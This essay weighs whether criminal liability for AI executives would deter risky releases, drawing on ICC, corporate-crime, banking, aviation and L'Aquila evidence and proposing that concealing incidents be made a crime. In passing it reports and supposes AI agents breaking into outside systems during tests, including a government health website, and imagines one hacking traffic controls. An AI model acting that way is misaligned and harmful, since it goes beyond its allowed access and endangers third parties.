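Baker, the economist who compared AI executives to drunk drivers, argues in Common Dreams that the risk of an AI disaster would fall substantially if Sam Altman, Elon Musk and their peers knew they might spend much of their lives in prison. He mainly has in mind disasters smaller than extinction, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. He does not trust the present federal government to prosecute, so he looks to the states to do it.

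Tsetis (2026), an investor in Anthropic and xAI, makes a similar argument in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. He once ran a company that sold hair-growth supplements, and he says his legal responsibility for their safety kept him awake at night. He thinks it made him look for dangers that were not on any checklist. He would hold AI executives personally liable if they knowingly released a seriously risky system, ignored their safety teams or hid problems, but he leaves open whether the liability should be criminal.

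American food law, which covers supplements, already goes further than he asks. Slabe cites *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a supermarket chain, who was fined $250 because there were rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Park knew about the violation, though he could have avoided conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

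Tsetis can't know how he would have behaved without that liability. The drunk-driving comparison has a different weakness. Police can stop and test drivers who haven't hit anybody, but nobody patrols AI laboratories that way. Criminologists increasingly think the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. On that view, a 20% chance of one year in prison deters more than a 1% chance of twenty years, although a simple model that multiplies chance by severity treats them as equal, at 0.2 expected years each. The long sentences in the superintelligence bills would therefore matter less than the chance of a breach being detected.

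Detection matters even more in case D, the training run with a 10% chance of human extinction. Its leaders already accept a one-in-ten chance of dying, so a penalty after a catastrophe gives them no further reason to hold back. A high chance of arrest for starting the run might still deter them.

### The ICC's effect on killings

If the prospect of trial in The Hague restrains governments, those that have joined the ICC should kill fewer civilians than those that have not. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, tested this on 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945, using media-based counts of civilians whom government forces killed intentionally between 1989 and 2011. After adjusting for type of government, ongoing wars and other differences, they estimated that member governments killed about 53 civilians for every 100 killed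 by non-members. The difference was larger where governments received more foreign aid, which suggests that leaders feared losing outside support as well as going to prison.

However, countries do not join at random. An openGlobalRights critique of an earlier version of the study points out that rulers who expect to commit atrocities have a reason to stay out, while those who join may never have planned any. Libya, Sudan and Syria, for example, had not joined. In many countries that did join, killings had already fallen in the year or so before they joined. Jo and Simmons tried to correct for this by comparing similar members and non-members, but no such method can adjust for a ruler's private plans. Membership may therefore explain much less of the difference than their estimate suggests.

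The results for rebel groups were weaker still. Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction after another researcher found duplicate entries in the rebel data. They had originally estimated that each additional ICC action, such as an investigation or a warrant, reduced killings by rebels by about 17%. The corrected figures imply a reduction of about 11%, which is only marginally statistically significant. They also imply that rebels killed about 70% more civilians in countries that had joined the ICC. The correction did not affect the results for governments.

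*Effective Threat, Ineffective Action* (Alleyne and Morales-Arilla, 2026) compares weekly killings in Venezuela before and after two dates, rather than comparing countries. After six states asked the ICC prosecutor to investigate the Venezuelan government in September 2018, killings by nationally commanded forces fell by an estimated 32%, from about 36 a week to 25. Killings by local forces, which had less to fear from the court, did not change significantly. There was no comparable fall after the prosecutor concluded in December 2020 that crimes against humanity had probably occurred.

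Alleyne and Morales-Arilla think the threat of prosecution works while people can still avoid it by behaving better. They think that by 2020, Venezuela's leaders believed only staying in power could protect them. This explanation is plausible, but it covers two events in one country and comes from a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. If it also holds for companies, the threat gives an executive a reason to stop a dangerous test while he can still avoid a trial, but a reason to delete the logs once he thinks he is already guilty.

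Other research is mixed. Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, cites a study that found atrocities in Congo increased around Lubanga's conviction in 2012 but declined after another militia leader, Bosco Ntaganda, surrendered in 2013. Dancy's own comparison of countries links more and longer sentences from international courts to fewer atrocities over time. He attributes this mainly to the norms that sentences express, and less to fear. If he is right, a single conviction could change what engineers and investors consider acceptable, even if most executives never expected to be charged.

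All these studies concern deliberate violence. AI executives depend on customers, investors and staff, so they may fear disgrace more than a militia leader does. But a militia leader can stop ordering killings more easily than an executive can judge correctly which experiment is too dangerous.

### What reduces corporate crime

Studies of corporate offences are a closer comparison, though their results are no clearer. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, found 265 eligible studies of how laws, inspections and penalties affect offending by companies and their managers. They judged the overall findings "inconclusive". Of the 25 average effects they calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong. Where they could compare study designs, more rigorous studies tended to find less deterrence.

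Combinations of measures did best, correlating with less offending at 0.114 across six studies of companies. That correlation accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in offending. The studies also compared companies at a single point in time, so they cannot show that the measures caused the difference.

In a follow-up analysis, *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 effects from 58 studies and reached a similar result. Punishment alone had no significant effect on companies, regulation had a significant effect in some analyses, and combinations of measures worked consistently for both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections with some education and cooperation. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) published a protocol for an updated review, which a research database lists as ongoing.

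These results don't show that prison fails to deter executives, partly because there are so few prosecutions to study. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time, and note that companies rarely face criminal penalties and that nobody knows how criminal, civil and regulatory action together affect offending. The evidence is too weak to justify Baker's confidence that liability would substantially reduce the risk. It gives somewhat more support to a criminal offence attached to a system of inspections, which a national government could create much more easily than the ICC could.

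### Named duties for bankers

Britain has made senior bankers personally accountable since March 2016. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each has a written statement of their responsibilities. Regulators can fine them or ban them from the industry if a breach occurs in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

One case closely resembles a bad software release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Five years later a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier running the system was ready. The regulator did not have to prove that he expected the failure.

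A criminal offence took effect alongside the regime. Under it, a senior banker can go to prison for up to seven years if he takes a decision that he knows may cause his bank to fail, his conduct falls far below what anyone could reasonably expect, and the bank does fail. Parliament could adapt this offence for case C, in which a company releases a model despite internal warnings and a group uses it to kill thousands. Prosecutors do not appear to have used the banking offence in its first decade, so there are no known convictions by which to judge it.

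In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, about 95% of those surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, and the evaluation had no comparison group of similar bankers outside the regime. Other reforms after the 2008 financial crisis were also changing how banks worked. The evaluation is reasonable evidence that a large industry can operate with duties assigned to named people, but it only weakly supports the claim that those duties prevented misconduct.

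### Why aviation keeps blame separate

Tsetis thinks personal liability meant he heard about problems sooner. But it could also make engineers slower to report a mistake if they fear that doing so will send them or their managers to prison.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake a few weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

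International aviation rules separate safety investigations from blame because investigators need pilots and mechanics to admit what they did, and people are less candid if their statements may be used to convict them. Under Annex 13 to the main aviation treaty, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. The annex says that any proceedings to assign blame should be separate, and it limits the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings. People can still be prosecuted. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at an air traffic control company over a mid-air collision that had killed 71 people.

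Denmark's experience suggests that protecting people who report can greatly increase reporting. A 2001 law made reports by aviation staff confidential and generally protected those who reported promptly, but it also made failing to report an offence. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because the law changed several things at once, protection may not explain all of the rise, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

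### The L'Aquila scientists

The trial that scientists most often cite as a warning followed an earthquake that killed more than 300 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila in April 2009. Six days earlier, experts had met there to discuss a series of small tremors. Bernardo De Bernardinis, a civil protection official, wrongly told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because they released energy. Some families later said that such reassurance had persuaded them to stay indoors.

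In October 2012 an Italian court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had assessed the danger carelessly and reassured the public. Many reports wrongly suggested that they were prosecuted for failing to predict the earthquake. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who then headed Italy's commission on major risks, resigned in protest, saying that its members could not work calmly under such conditions. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

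The scientists spent years as defendants before their acquittals became final, which could discourage others from giving advice. But they had not caused the earthquake and could not stop it, whereas an AI executive can cancel a training run. Their case is a stronger argument against prosecuting outside evaluators who wrongly judge a model safe than against prosecuting the executive who releases it.

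### What companies disclosed in 2026

Three disclosures from 2026 show how differently AI companies behave when reporting is largely voluntary. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions that, as Slabe notes, it had not previously noticed. This shows that a company can report its failures even when it faces no criminal penalty for staying silent. But Anthropic looked for the intrusions only after a rival's failure had become public, and the problem it disclosed, a misunderstanding with a testing partner, was easier to admit than an ignored warning would have been.

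Google confirmed an incident only after the press had reported it. The company may have been preparing a statement anyway, but the order of events suggests that outsiders should not rely on companies alone to disclose incidents.

OpenAI's delay in telling Australia that its agent had broken into the Medicare website is harder to interpret, because the company may have noticed late, wanted to establish the facts first, or worried about its legal position. If fear of liability caused the delay, a new criminal offence could make companies slower to report future incidents. An offence of late reporting could speed up reporting if the cause was the lack of a firm deadline.

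These cases cannot show which explanation is right, because no comparable company faced a criminal penalty for its failures. They also leave out incidents that stayed secret. Voluntary reporting works fairly well if companies disclosed three incidents out of four, but hardly works if they disclosed three out of thirty.

### Punishing concealment instead of error

Lawmakers could make it a crime to hide a serious incident, while leaving honest mistakes to regulators and civil courts. Since 2000, American car safety law has allowed up to 15 years in prison for anyone who deliberately misleads the regulator about a defect that has killed or seriously injured people. The law spares a person who did not know that the false report would lead to such harm and who corrects it within a reasonable time.

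For AI, the law would first have to define which incidents companies must report and how soon. The offence would then suit case A, in which agents under test break into outside companies, because a manager would be safer reporting the intrusion than hiding it. It would also apply in case C if executives had withheld required warnings from a regulator. It would not apply in case D if the laboratory openly announced its 10% estimate and continued. Lawmakers would still need a separate rule against the run itself.

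The law could also give some protection to a person who reports promptly. It might bar prosecutors from using the report against that person, but let them use evidence they found independently. Full immunity would be riskier, because a company could run a reckless test, report the result within the deadline and run the test again the following month. Excluding deliberate and repeated violations from immunity would reduce that problem.

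Whistleblower rules help by raising the chance that somebody will detect a breach. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. But companies can discourage reports without dismissing anyone. Until May 2024, OpenAI had exit agreements under which departing staff could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company. A strong rule would cancel such agreements, cover contractors as well as employees, and protect junior staff who took part in the conduct they report.

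Punishing executives who try to identify a whistleblower would help too. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 after he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter to the bank.

Limiting criminal liability to people who can stop a test or a release would let engineers report their own mistakes without fearing prison. Their reports would still be evidence against executives, who might prefer not to receive them. The British banking regime suggests addressing this by giving a named executive a duty to stay informed. An executive who arranged not to hear bad news would breach that duty and could be fined or banned, with prison reserved for executives who knew of a serious danger or concealed it.

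### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers would need a count of incidents that did not depend on the companies' honesty. Suppose companies report 10 incidents in the year before a new offence takes effect and 20 in the year after. They may have become less safe or more candid. If auditors with full access to the logs find 40 incidents in each year, the reported number rose because companies disclosed half of their incidents instead of a quarter. A fall in the auditors' count would be better evidence that companies had become safer than a fall in the number they reported.

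Researchers testing whether the law deters recklessness would have trouble finding a comparison group, because the same few companies operate almost everywhere. If the offence applied only to developers above a certain size, researchers could compare those just above the threshold with those just below it, but there might be only two or three on each side. They could also ask randomly chosen engineers what they would do after a fictional accident under different legal rules. The answers might overstate the law's effect, however, because Simpson and colleagues found that studies based on self-reports generally show more deterrence than those based on official records.

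No study could directly measure how the threat of prosecution affects the risk of a catastrophe. If that risk were 1% a year and a new law halved it, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 90% to 95%, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the law had worked. Researchers would have to study smaller incidents and assume that whatever prevents them also prevents the largest ones.
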